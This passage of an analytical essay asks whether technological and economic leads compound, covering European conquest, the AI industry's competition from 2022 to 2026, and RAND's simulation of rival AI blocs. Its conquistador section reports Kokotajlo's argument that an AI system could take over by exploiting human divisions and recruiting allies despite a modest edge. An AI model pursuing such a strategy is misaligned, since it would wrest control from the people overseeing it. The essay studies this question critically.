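Hoffman (2006), in *Why Is It That Europeans Ended Up Conquering the Rest of the Globe?*, supports the argument with weapon prices from England, France and Germany, and with physical measures of military productivity. The clearest measure is the rate of successful fire per French infantryman, which rose about tenfold between 1600 and 1750 as flintlocks replaced older muskets and bayonets replaced pikes. This growth of about 1.5% a year was extremely fast for the time. If another region had started level and improved by 0.5% a year,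 French infantry would have been nearly five times as productive as that region's by 1750. Records from outside Europe are much thinner, so the actual gap is uncertain.

This learning turned a small difference into a large one, but the feedback occurred across a group of competing states, which copied each other's weapons and hired each other's experts.

### Were European armies strong outside Europe?

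The political scientist J. C. Sharman disputes that Europeans were militarily superior, at least before the late 18th century. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), he points out that the large drilled armies of European wars rarely went overseas. Europeans went to Asia and Africa in small expeditions, often under private companies, and survived by respecting local rulers and finding local partners. When they challenged a strong state on land, they usually lost. The Mughal Empire defeated the English East India Company in the 1680s, the Chinese commander Koxinga drove the Dutch out of Taiwan in 1662, and Omani forces took Mombasa from the Portuguese in 1698. In Europe itself, the Ottomans were still able to besiege Vienna in 1683.

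The timing of conquest partly supports him. By a common estimate, Europeans controlled about 35% of the world's land in 1800, much of it in the Americas and Siberia, and 84% in 1914. More than half of the expansion came after the Industrial Revolution began, when steamships, modern rifles and quinine against malaria gave Europeans an advantage that was no longer small.

Hoffman and Sharman disagree less about the sea. In Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016), Hoffman said that gunpowder lets a few people have a lot of influence, and this was most true of armed ships and coastal forts. Sharman accepts that Europeans were strong at sea but thinks this mattered little to Asian empires, which drew most of their revenue from land. The productivity figures measure how well Europeans fought each other, not how often their methods worked in Bengal or the Congo, so they can't settle the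 disagreement.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

A few early expeditions did win astonishing victories. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020), Kokotajlo uses three of them to argue that an actor can conquer without having more power than all its opponents combined. He thinks a modest lead in technology and strategy could be enough if the actor can exploit divisions and recruit local forces, and that an AI system might do the same. He warns that he isn't a historian and hadn't studied the cases in detail. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says that reading more history didn't change his overall opinion.

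| | Cortés in Mexico, 1519–21 | Pizarro in Peru, 1532–33 | Afonso in the Indian Ocean, 1507–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European soldiers | About 500 at first, 900 at the final siege | 168 | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local allies | At least 75,000 at the siege | Many, mostly after the first victory | Some |
| Disease | Smallpox from 1520 | An epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor | No important role |
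| Divisions among opponents | Enemies and subjects of the Aztecs | A civil war that had just ended | Rival ports and rulers |

Steel, horses and guns helped Cortés and his Spaniards survive their first battles and made them worth having as allies. They captured the Aztec emperor Moctezuma in his own capital, but in 1520 the Aztecs killed hundreds of them and drove out the rest. Cortés won the following year with armed boats on the lake around the city and an army that was about 99% native. Many of his allies came from Tlaxcala, which had resisted the Aztecs for decades without defeating them. Afterwards the Spaniards led native armies against neighbouring peoples, so one conquest supplied soldiers for the next.

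In November 1532 the Inca emperor Atahualpa came to meet Francisco Pizarro's Spaniards in the town of Cajamarca, bringing several thousand lightly armed or unarmed attendants. Pizarro ambushed them and seized him. Pizarro knew how Cortés had captured Moctezuma, while Atahualpa had probably never heard of either man. This advantage in information depended more on ships and writing than on intelligence. The Inca civil war also left many Andean peoples willing to help the Spaniards. Even so, a major revolt nearly drove the Spaniards out in 1536, and an independent Inca state survived until 1572.

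Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese governor in India, took Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515. His conquests are the best evidence for the role of technology, because his opponents also had gunpowder and shared most Eurasian diseases with the Portuguese. Ships with heavy guns let him choose where to attack and concentrate his small force on one port at a time. He gained harbours and influence over trade but no large inland territories, and he failed to take Aden, which guarded the route to the Red Sea.

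Critics object that European success in the Americas was due mostly to disease, native allies and political division. Afonso's success shows that disease wasn't necessary everywhere, but it doesn't show that Cortés could have won without it. Surviving accounts also make it hard to judge the allies' contribution. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and portrayed native people as childlike. Such writers had little reason to admit that the Tlaxcalans had their own strategy.

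No one can sensibly say what percentage of these victories was due to technology or cunning. The Spaniards lost in Mexico on their own, and the Tlaxcalans had never taken the capital without them, so the result depended on both. Good strategy explains the alliance in Mexico, but not the old hatreds that made it possible. In Peru, it explains the ambush but not the civil war. Technology accounts for the largest share of the victory in the Indian Ocean, but much less was won there.

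Europe's technological lead over the Americas was also so large that Mexico and Peru are poor examples of a small edge. It is less certain which technologies mattered most. The LessWrong post *predictions questions about conquistadors* tentatively ranks steel armour as most important to Cortés, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns, but gives only a 20% chance that this order is right.

The three cases are famous because the expeditions succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 and led about 300 men inland. Four of them eventually reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto took more than 600 soldiers through what is now the south-eastern United States between 1539 and 1543. The expedition lost about half its men, including de Soto himself, and conquered nothing. Both expeditions had steel, horses and guns, and de Soto had been with Pizarro at Cajamarca. A historian would have to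 count all such expeditions, including the failures, to estimate how often a small, well-armed group wins.

### A second Great Divergence?

In January 2026 the White House published the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, which asks whether AI could separate leading countries from the rest as industrialisation did. The paper takes the term "Great Divergence" from Pomeranz. Its evidence for an American lead is mainly figures on investment, computing power, AI models and their use.

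AI resources are concentrated in the United States, but its lead in results is much smaller. The United States has about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to a May 2025 estimate, though by the paper's own account the data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's large AI computing clusters. Seven countries have models among the top 200, and the last of them, Israel, is only 11 months behind the United States. Americans account for only 19% of visits to ChatGPT, and middle-income countries accounted for about half of all generative AI use in 2024.

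Low-income countries account for less than 1%. This is the closest parallel to the original divergence, in which poorer countries eventually acquired new technologies but used them much less. But such a gap would separate users from non-users, and wouldn't by itself put one leading country above the others.

The size of the effect is also very uncertain. The Council of Economic Advisers cites estimates that AI will raise output by between about 1% and 45%, mostly within a decade. According to Comin and Mestieri's figures, the income of Western countries relative to the rest rose 3.8-fold between 1820 and 2000. If the United States got the full 45% and other countries got nothing, its relative income would rise only 1.45-fold. The earlier divergence took a growth advantage of only about 0.75 percentage points a year, sustained for 180 years. A one-off gain from AI would not repeat it. AI would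 also have to keep American growth faster than other countries' for a long time.

The paper mentions a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which AI can do all human work and output grows by 45% a year. At that rate, a country 11 months ahead of an otherwise identical rival would have an economy 41% larger. But the paper's analysis excludes this kind of AI, and so omits the case in which a large divergence is most plausible. The paper is also partly an argument for policy. The Council advises the president, and the paper ends by describing what he is doing to keep the United States ahead.

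### One history and no lasting winner

Europe's rise happened only once. Coal, colonies, competing rulers, Atlantic merchants and a culture of open enquiry were all present in the same few countries at about the same time, so an explanation based on any one of them fits the outcome. Comparisons with China help, but China differed from Europe in all these ways at once. Historians can't rerun the 18th century without American cotton to see whether Britain still industrialises, but they can check parts of an explanation, such as whether wages diverged before coal became important.

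Europe was also never a single actor. Portugal led the way into the Indian Ocean but lost much of its trade and many of its forts to the Dutch in the 17th century. Spain had the richest colonies in 1600, but by 1800 Britain had passed both Spain and the Netherlands. Britain industrialised first and came to rule about a quarter of the world's land. But the United States and Germany had overtaken its industry by 1914, and it lost most of its empire in the 20 years after 1947.

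Rivals copied whichever European state was ahead and allied against it. Coalitions defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. In Hoffman's model, a permanent victory for any one ruler would have ended the competition that made European armies effective.

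## The AI industry from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. At that point, it had the best model and the best-known product. If leads in AI tend to widen, OpenAI should have been further ahead in 2026 than in 2023. Four years is a short time to test this, but outsiders score most new models soon after release, so the lead is easier to follow than in any of the earlier cases.

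### How often the top place changed hands

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into a score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, including Claude 3 Opus, and their median time at the top was about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

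But the new top model often came from the same company as the old one. By the scores and release dates in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI had the top model for all but about six weeks between September 2024 and June 2026. Google led during those six weeks, in two periods of about three weeks each. OpenAI's position was therefore much more stable than the turnover of models suggests, but OpenAI didn't pull away from its competitors. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 came out only 12 weeks after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and scored higher.

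The margins were sometimes tiny. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. In Epoch AI's later table, GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 161.3 to 161.0. Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new results arrive and counts any increase as a change of leader, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

Other rankings differ on which model leads. In the first week of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led an index run by the company Artificial Analysis with 60 points, one more than Claude Opus 5.5 (Souissi, *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 then took the lead with 65 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). But at the end of the month, Fable 5.2 was eighth on Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers, and only 26 points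 separated first place from tenth (IT之家, *AI 大模型周榜*, 2026). By the standard Elo formula, people would prefer the first model to the tenth about 54% of the time.

### How far behind the followers are

Anyone can download open-weight models, so their lag behind the best models shows how quickly a lead disappears. Epoch AI first estimated the average lag at three months, or about 7 index points. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI reported that it had averaged four months, or 8 points, since January.

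| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, earlier estimate | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber tests, models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber tests, 2026 models | 4 to 7 months |
| Furniture-assembly test, 2026 | About 7 months |

The estimate of four months may be too low. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, an 8-point gain would take about seven months. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scores slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out seven months earlier. The furniture test in the table comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

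Developers can also prepare their models for well-known tests. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. But testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting could exaggerate the gap on private benchmarks.

The cyber figures are from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the simulations, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost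 seven months before it. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks.

AISI warned that the shorter lag might not last. Some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen came in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and no open-weight model had yet matched them. British and American government testers later found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

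The Decoder suggests that distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, may explain the gap. A follower that does this gets the leader's answers without repeating the research behind them, but mostly for the kinds of questions it thinks to ask. Its model could then do well on ordinary tests but badly on rare, difficult tasks, such as finding a new way to break into a web browser. The follower would also struggle to overtake the leader this way, because it has to wait for each new model before copying its answers.

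### A later entrant catches up

Several researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but by late 2026 it may have been the larger business. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, puts Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $81 billion in November 2026 and OpenAI's at about $70 billion.

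These figures are unaudited, and OpenAI and Anthropic may count revenue differently. Axios published a similar figure for OpenAI in September, citing unnamed sources. In August, one unnamed source told Reuters that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

If the figures are roughly right, OpenAI's early start didn't lock in the market. Arthur estimated that a newcomer often has to be two or three times better than a locked-in rival, and Anthropic's models were not nearly that far ahead of OpenAI's. A business that uses a model through its own software can often switch to another with little work.

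Anthropic didn't need to take OpenAI's customers, though. OpenAI's finance chief put its 2025 run rate at more than $20 billion, so OpenAI's revenue has probably more than tripled since then. When a market grows this fast, a newcomer can rely mainly on people who haven't yet chosen a supplier. Lock-in may become more visible once there are fewer new customers to win.

### Does a better model earn disproportionately more?

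In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, observed that AI revenue had risen about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index. If better models caused all of that growth, each additional point would add more revenue than the last. A developer would earn 17% more than a rival one point behind it, and 3.4 times as much as a rival eight points behind.

But the observation compares earlier and later dates, and much else changed between them. Models improved by 14 points a year, so a tenfold rise in revenue per 15 points is nearly a ninefold rise per year. Over the same period, many firms used AI for the first time and built products around it. If this growing adoption would have tripled revenue each year even without better models, a 15-point improvement would account for only about a threefold rise. Nobody knows how much of the growth came from better models,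 partly because people adopt AI sooner when it improves.

Comparing rivals at the same date would largely avoid this problem. Parekh gives the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI the same score, and the two companies' estimated run rates differ by about 16%. That is compatible with the tenfold pattern but also with a much flatter one, since we can't tell how run rates change with scores from two companies with equal scores.

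### User data, talent and automated research

A developer with more users can collect more conversations and use them to improve its next model. ChatGPT gave OpenAI an early advantage of this kind, but Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 within a year. User data may have helped OpenAI stay in front after September 2024, but later entrants followed a few months behind, perhaps because developers can also pay people to write training examples or train on a rival's outputs.

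A successful developer also attracts talented researchers, but they can leave and take what they know with them. The most important example is Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, and by November 2026 one of its models was 28th in Arena's ranking for web design. Talented researchers can therefore help competitors catch up as well as extend a developer's lead, but these cases don't show which effect is larger.

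AI that does AI research could produce much stronger feedback. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models, so they need an independent check. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

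These two results are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. The 1.35 figure could be too low if Claude also speeds up the work that people lead, or too high if Claude's part still takes time.

Outside analysts haven't found runaway acceleration either. Cunningham and colleagues think today's feedback loops are too weak for it. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), argues that OpenAI's models have made little progress on real research tasks. Epoch AI's index has risen in a straight line since September 2024. But the index doesn't measure research output, and automation at Anthropic rose so recently that much of its effect may not have appeared yet. Even a large effect would widen the lead only if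 rivals couldn't automate their own research about as effectively.

### Can money buy a lasting lead?

The leader can also spend its revenue on computing power. Parekh puts future computing commitments at $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this kind of spending eventually buys very little advantage. They use a formula that other researchers fitted to the training of language models:

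loss = 1.7 + 1070 × *C*⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and *C* is the amount of computation used to train it. No amount of computation brings the loss below 1.7, because some text is unpredictable. Halving the part above 1.7 takes nearly 90 times as much computation.

In the simulation, a poor developer spends $1,000 on every model. Better chips and algorithms still multiply its effective computation by 3.9 each year. A rich developer gets the same improvements and also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year.

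| Years since the start | Rich developer's spending | Gap in loss | Poor developer's avoidable loss, compared with the rich one's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0 | 1 times |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 1.9 times |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 7 times |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.03 | 19 times |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the rich developer keeps spending more. (Murray's article for MIT Sloan, *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, puts the peak at roughly five years, but the paper's formula gives 3.3.) Gundlach and colleagues find that the peak comes after about ten years when they use an older estimate of the returns to computation.

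The evidence from actual models is mixed. The best models available at a fixed low price quickly approached the best models overall on a difficult knowledge test. With model size as a rough guide to training cost, however, the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

Some models in Epoch AI's table scored lower than their training computation would suggest. By a speculative estimate, xAI's Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ operations in training, and it scored 147 in July 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro used about a fiftieth as many and scored 150 nine months later. DeepSeek could draw on newer methods, and the estimate of its model's training computation wouldn't reflect any help from distillation.

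However, these companies aren't poor developers in the simulation's sense. DeepSeek's main model used about three times as much computation in April 2026 as in March 2025, so the short lag of open-weight models doesn't show that a developer on a fixed budget could keep up. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether their argument holds for newer methods, in which models learn by trial and error or from text they generate themselves.

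### When a small gap in error is a large gap in value

The gap in loss shrinks, but the poor developer's avoidable loss becomes a larger and larger multiple of the rich one's, as the last column of the table shows. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a reply from the same MIT group, shows that this growing ratio can matter a great deal.

In one thought experiment, two software engineers use AI differently. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. Since success can't exceed 100%, cheap models eventually become almost as good as expensive ones for this work. The other engineer wants the AI to work alone for as long as possible. As in Kremer's O-ring model, halving the chance of a mistake at each step roughly doubles the length of task the AI can complete. If mistakes fall in proportion to avoidable loss, the rich developer's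 model could handle tasks seven times as long after ten years and 19 times as long after 15.

Fogelson and colleagues prove a general rule for two developers whose computing power grows exponentially at different rates. If a measure of performance has an upper limit, the gap between the developers on that measure eventually closes. If the measure has no limit and grows smoothly enough, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. A single logarithm grows too fast: if one developer's computing power rises tenfold a year and the other's a hundredfold, the base-10 logarithms after *t* years are *t* and 2*t*, so the gap keeps widening.

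A cheap smartphone can beat the world chess champion, so a better chess program adds nothing for someone who wants to beat people, though it still matters to someone who wants to beat other programs. Similarly, in a winner-take-all contest between AI developers, such as a contract for whichever model scores highest, the richer developer could keep winning even as its advantage shrinks towards zero.

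Fogelson and colleagues assume that everyone benefits from new algorithms. If a leader kept its discoveries secret, followers would progress more slowly, but as long as some progress was shared, they would still eventually catch up on measures with an upper limit. Export controls on chips would likewise delay a rival on these measures, but could keep it behind permanently on measures without a limit.

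### Few leaders, but falling prices

The cost of computing power also affects how many developers can compete at the top. Fogelson and colleagues think it has allowed a handful of companies to offer more powerful AI than anyone else. They expect a few rich companies to dominate where ever-better performance is valuable, and many developers to compete where adequate performance is enough. In Arena's general ranking for late November 2026, Google, Anthropic and Meta held the top ten places. OpenAI had none of them, although its models did better in some other rankings.

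The leading companies still compete on price. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November at $8 per million tokens (pieces of text) of input and $40 per million of output, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price, also down from $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. A company with a secure monopoly would have had less reason to cut its prices. High training costs may keep the number of leading developers small, but there is still more than one.

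### Models that outsiders can't use

Public rankings can miss a developer's lead if it withholds its best model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, after selected partners had begun using it to find and fix software flaws. In June, 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's index table lists an early version of Mythos Preview without a score, so OpenAI's lead that spring may have been smaller than the index showed.

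Any hidden lead seems to have been short, at least in cyber capability. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month, and AISI grouped the two models together when it described the jump.

Restricted releases were common by November. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and OpenAI offered it only to approved security customers. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations it had verified. TecAdmin describes Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, so a restricted model isn't always more intelligent.

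A developer could go further and use its best model only for its own research. The model would then earn no direct revenue and appear in no rankings. Rivals also couldn't distil it, so they would lose one of the ways they have kept up.

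## A simulation of two rival blocs with advanced AI

The AI industry's record covers only four years, during which people still did most of the work. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (RAND, February 2026), RAND researcher Tobias Sytsma simulated what would happen to a lead once AI could do all the work. He modeled two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower. The leader became 100 times as rich as the follower in about half of the runs, but that figure depends mostly on one assumption.

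### The equations

The model tracks three gaps between the blocs: in technology (*T*), or how good their AI is; in deployment (*D*), or how widely they use it; and in hardware (*H*), such as chips and data centres. Each gap is the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. With some letters changed, the equations are:

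d*T*/d*t* = *aT* + *β* min(*D*, *H*) + *s*₁

d*D*/d*t* = *bD* + *ρT* − *τ* max(*D* − *H*, 0) + *s*₂

d*H*/d*t* = *cH* + *μY* + *s*₃

A bloc learns only from AI that it has the hardware to run, so the model uses min(*D*, *H*), the smaller of the deployment gap *D* and the hardware gap *H*. The term max(*D* − *H*, 0) is the amount, if any, by which *D* exceeds *H*. If investment responds quickly to productivity, the income gap *Y* equals *T* plus min(*D*, *H*). In a slower version, factories and machinery take years to adjust, so part of the income gap appears later.

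| Parameter | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Effect of the technology gap on itself: negative if the follower catches up, positive if better AI speeds up AI research | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| *b* | Rate at which the deployment gap closes | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| *c* | Rate at which the hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| *β* | How much using AI improves it | 0 to 1 |
| *ρ* | How much better AI increases its use | 0 to 1 |
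| *μ* | How much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| *τ* | How strongly a hardware shortage limits use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ | The leader's temporary head start | 0 to 1 a year |

### Three routes to dominance

The wider the technology gap, the faster it can grow. If *a* is 0.1 and nothing else in the first equation has an effect, a 10% lead in technology becomes a twofold lead after 20 years. If *a* is 0.5, the same lead becomes twofold in four years and hundredfold in less than eight. Any positive *a* makes the gaps diverge, for all values of the other parameters within their ranges.

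If *a* is negative, the gap can still widen because the leader learns from deployment how to improve its AI, which then gets used more. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if *βρ* is larger than *ab*. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each close at 20% a year on their own, so *ab* is 0.04. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, *βρ* is 0.01 and the gaps close. If both are 0.3, *βρ* is 0.09 and the gaps widen.

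When hardware is scarce, the leader can spend its extra income on more of it, which lets it use more AI, learn more and earn more. With fast investment, the gaps widen if *βμ* is larger than *a*(*c* + *μ*). If *a* and *c* are both −0.2, *β* has to be above 0.2 when *μ* is 0.1 and above 0.6 when *μ* is 0.05. When *μ* is 0.02, no value of *β* in the range is high enough.

Sytsma therefore defines a decisive economic advantage by the feedback rather than the size of the lead. He uses the hundredfold income gap only to pick out the severe cases. To open that gap from equality in 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

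### What the runs found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time and drawing each parameter at random from a range of equally likely values. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. Before feedback adds to the lead, a typical three-month head start puts the leader about 13% ahead in technology, deployment and hardware. The largest two-year head start puts it about seven times ahead.

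| Head start | Gaps close | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 21% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 21% | 62% | 58% |

The length of the head start barely affects whether the gaps close, largely because in the equations it sets the size of the gap, while the other parameters determine whether the gap grows. A longer head start does make a hundredfold gap more likely, because the leader begins further along the same curve.

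In the remaining 28% of runs, the two blocs diverge too slowly to reach a hundredfold gap. Sytsma reports that the leader in these runs is on average only about 30% richer after 20 years, so even a regime that favours the leader may not bring it close to dominance in two decades.

### What the headline figure depends on

In a blog post also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma writes that "decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions", citing the 40% to 60% of runs that reached a hundredfold gap. But he draws *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of runs have a positive *a*, which assumes self-reinforcing technology, and therefore divergence, from the start.

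| Technology feedback | Runs, approximately | Hundredfold gaps | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing (*a* above 0) | 2,500 | 1,942 | 78% |
| Not self-reinforcing (*a* below 0) | 1,500 | 82 | 5% |

Without self-reinforcing technology, a hundredfold gap is rare, and the gap closes in more than half of the runs. The overall share averages two very different results, weighted by how much of the range lies on each side of zero.

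If we keep all the other ranges but assume only a 10% chance that *a* is positive, reweighting the same runs lowers the share with a hundredfold gap from 51% to 13%. With a 25% chance, the share is 24%. These aren't good estimates of the real probability either, because Sytsma had no evidence on *β* and *ρ* and so chose ranges that cover everything from no effect to a dominant one. He reports that the results hardly change with a different income threshold, capital share or depreciation rate, but he doesn't try a narrower range for *a*.

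The upper limit of 0.50 is a rough guess. AI software improves at a logarithmic rate of about 1.4 a year, which means it doubles every six months. Based on Eth and Davidson's work, Sytsma supposes that automated research makes progress four times as fast, which adds 4.2 a year. He assumes that half of this counts towards the quality of a bloc's technology and that a quarter of the leader's gain remains after copying. The result is 0.525, which he rounds down. If only a twentieth remained, the upper limit would be about 0.1, and *a* would be positive in only about a quarter of runs.

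This calculation also doesn't match the model. The calculation gives the amount by which the technology gap grows each year, whereas the model multiplies *a* by the current size of the gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Above that ratio, the gap in the model grows faster than the calculation implies, and it never stops accelerating. With *a* at 0.5, the first equation alone turns a 10% lead into a ratio with more than 900 digits after 20 years.

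The 82 other runs show that a leader could become dominant in this model without AI that speeds up its own improvement. In 80 of them the leader did so by reinvesting in hardware, and in only two by learning from deployment. Learning rarely led to dominance because deployment soon outgrows the hardware, and from then on the outcome depends on how fast the leader can build more. If hardware were unlimited, about 86% of random draws with a negative *a* would meet the learning condition.

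### Can the follower stop it?

Sytsma also tested policies that the follower adopts once the leader is five times as rich. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of new hardware. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other markets through technical standards and rules on government purchasing. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

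| Policy | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, medium | 1% | 15% |
| Containment, strong | 1% | 19% |

When strong denial fails, it still delays the hundredfold gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing technology and 6.9 years without it. With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial works about a quarter of the time if the follower starts early enough. Without self-reinforcement, the follower also has longer to act, because the median time to a hundredfold gap is 14.5 years instead of ten.

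The weak results for self-reinforcing technology are partly due to how Sytsma defined the policies. Strong denial lowers *a* by 0.06. Because *a* is drawn from between 0 and 0.50, this makes it negative in only 12% of draws. A policy that lowered *a* by 0.30 would presumably do much better, but nobody knows how much a real embargo would lower it. The figures for runs without self-reinforcement come from only about 80 cases.

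It is also unclear how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income would carry out full-stack denial. The follower would have to control something the leader needed, such as a mineral or a step in making chips. In practice, the United States has used chip controls to protect its lead rather than to catch up.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so a bloc can keep adding AI workers without running short of people to do the remaining tasks. This removes an important source of diminishing returns. Sytsma shows in an appendix that if people are still needed for some work, extra AI adds less output while AI is a small part of the workforce. This slows the growth of the income gap but doesn't necessarily prevent it.

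The feedback is also constant, so a follower that is behind by a factor of ten closes the same percentage of the logarithmic gap each year as one that is 10% behind, although it has far more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would eventually settle at a very large size instead of growing forever.

More surprisingly, the model doesn't include a lasting cognitive edge. The leader's extra ability is part of its head start and fades soon afterwards, so the gaps must then either close or grow. Suppose instead that the leader always adds 5% a year more to its technology than its rival does, while copying halves any gap every five years. If nothing else affects technology, the lead settles at about 43%. An actor that thinks somewhat better than its rival could therefore keep a moderate lead without becoming dominant.

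In the simulation, the two blocs have no allies, don't go to war and can't gain or lose from third countries. Their AI always does what they want. Sytsma says that the results describe income and not military power, that they aren't forecasts, and that they don't justify aggressive policies. In his account, a large shock or a well-chosen policy could still end a decisive economic advantage.

### Rival models from 2026 and late 2025

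Other models fill some of these gaps, though each also makes strong assumptions. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, Root (2026) treats the race between the United States and China as a game in which each country can sabotage the other. Both would grow most if they cooperated, but in the simplest version of the game they sabotage each other. In Sytsma's model, the leader faces no such attack while its lead is still small.

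*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. Suppose advanced AI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and costs 10 to develop, while a catastrophe would mean a loss of 500. If the AI is 95% likely to be safe, the winner expects to gain 60. If it is 80% likely to be safe, the winner expects to lose 30. The model assumes that the second country gets almost nothing, so it can't be evidence that the race is winner-take-all.

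*Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) models an American bloc, a Chinese bloc and "connector" countries, such as Mexico, that deal with both. The connectors face about 40% less friction in moving capital than the rival blocs face with each other, and they profit as go-betweens. If technology moved through them too, the leading bloc would find it harder to keep the other behind.

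*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates China and the United States with many interacting agents and finds a pattern of "U.S. leading and China accelerating". The United States keeps its lead as long as AI only assists people. Once AI produces independently, growth depends more on the number and ability of AI agents, which gives China a chance to catch up. In Sytsma's model, by contrast, leaders most often pull further ahead when AI is fully independent. The results differ because the two models have different assumptions about whose AI expands faster.

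*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes 10.6% of the gap each month, a figure chosen to fit a scenario, not measured. A follower six months behind then needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops completely, because copying slows as the gap shrinks. If the leader instead advances steadily and faster than the follower's own research, the gap settles at a fixed size, as in the example of a lasting edge.

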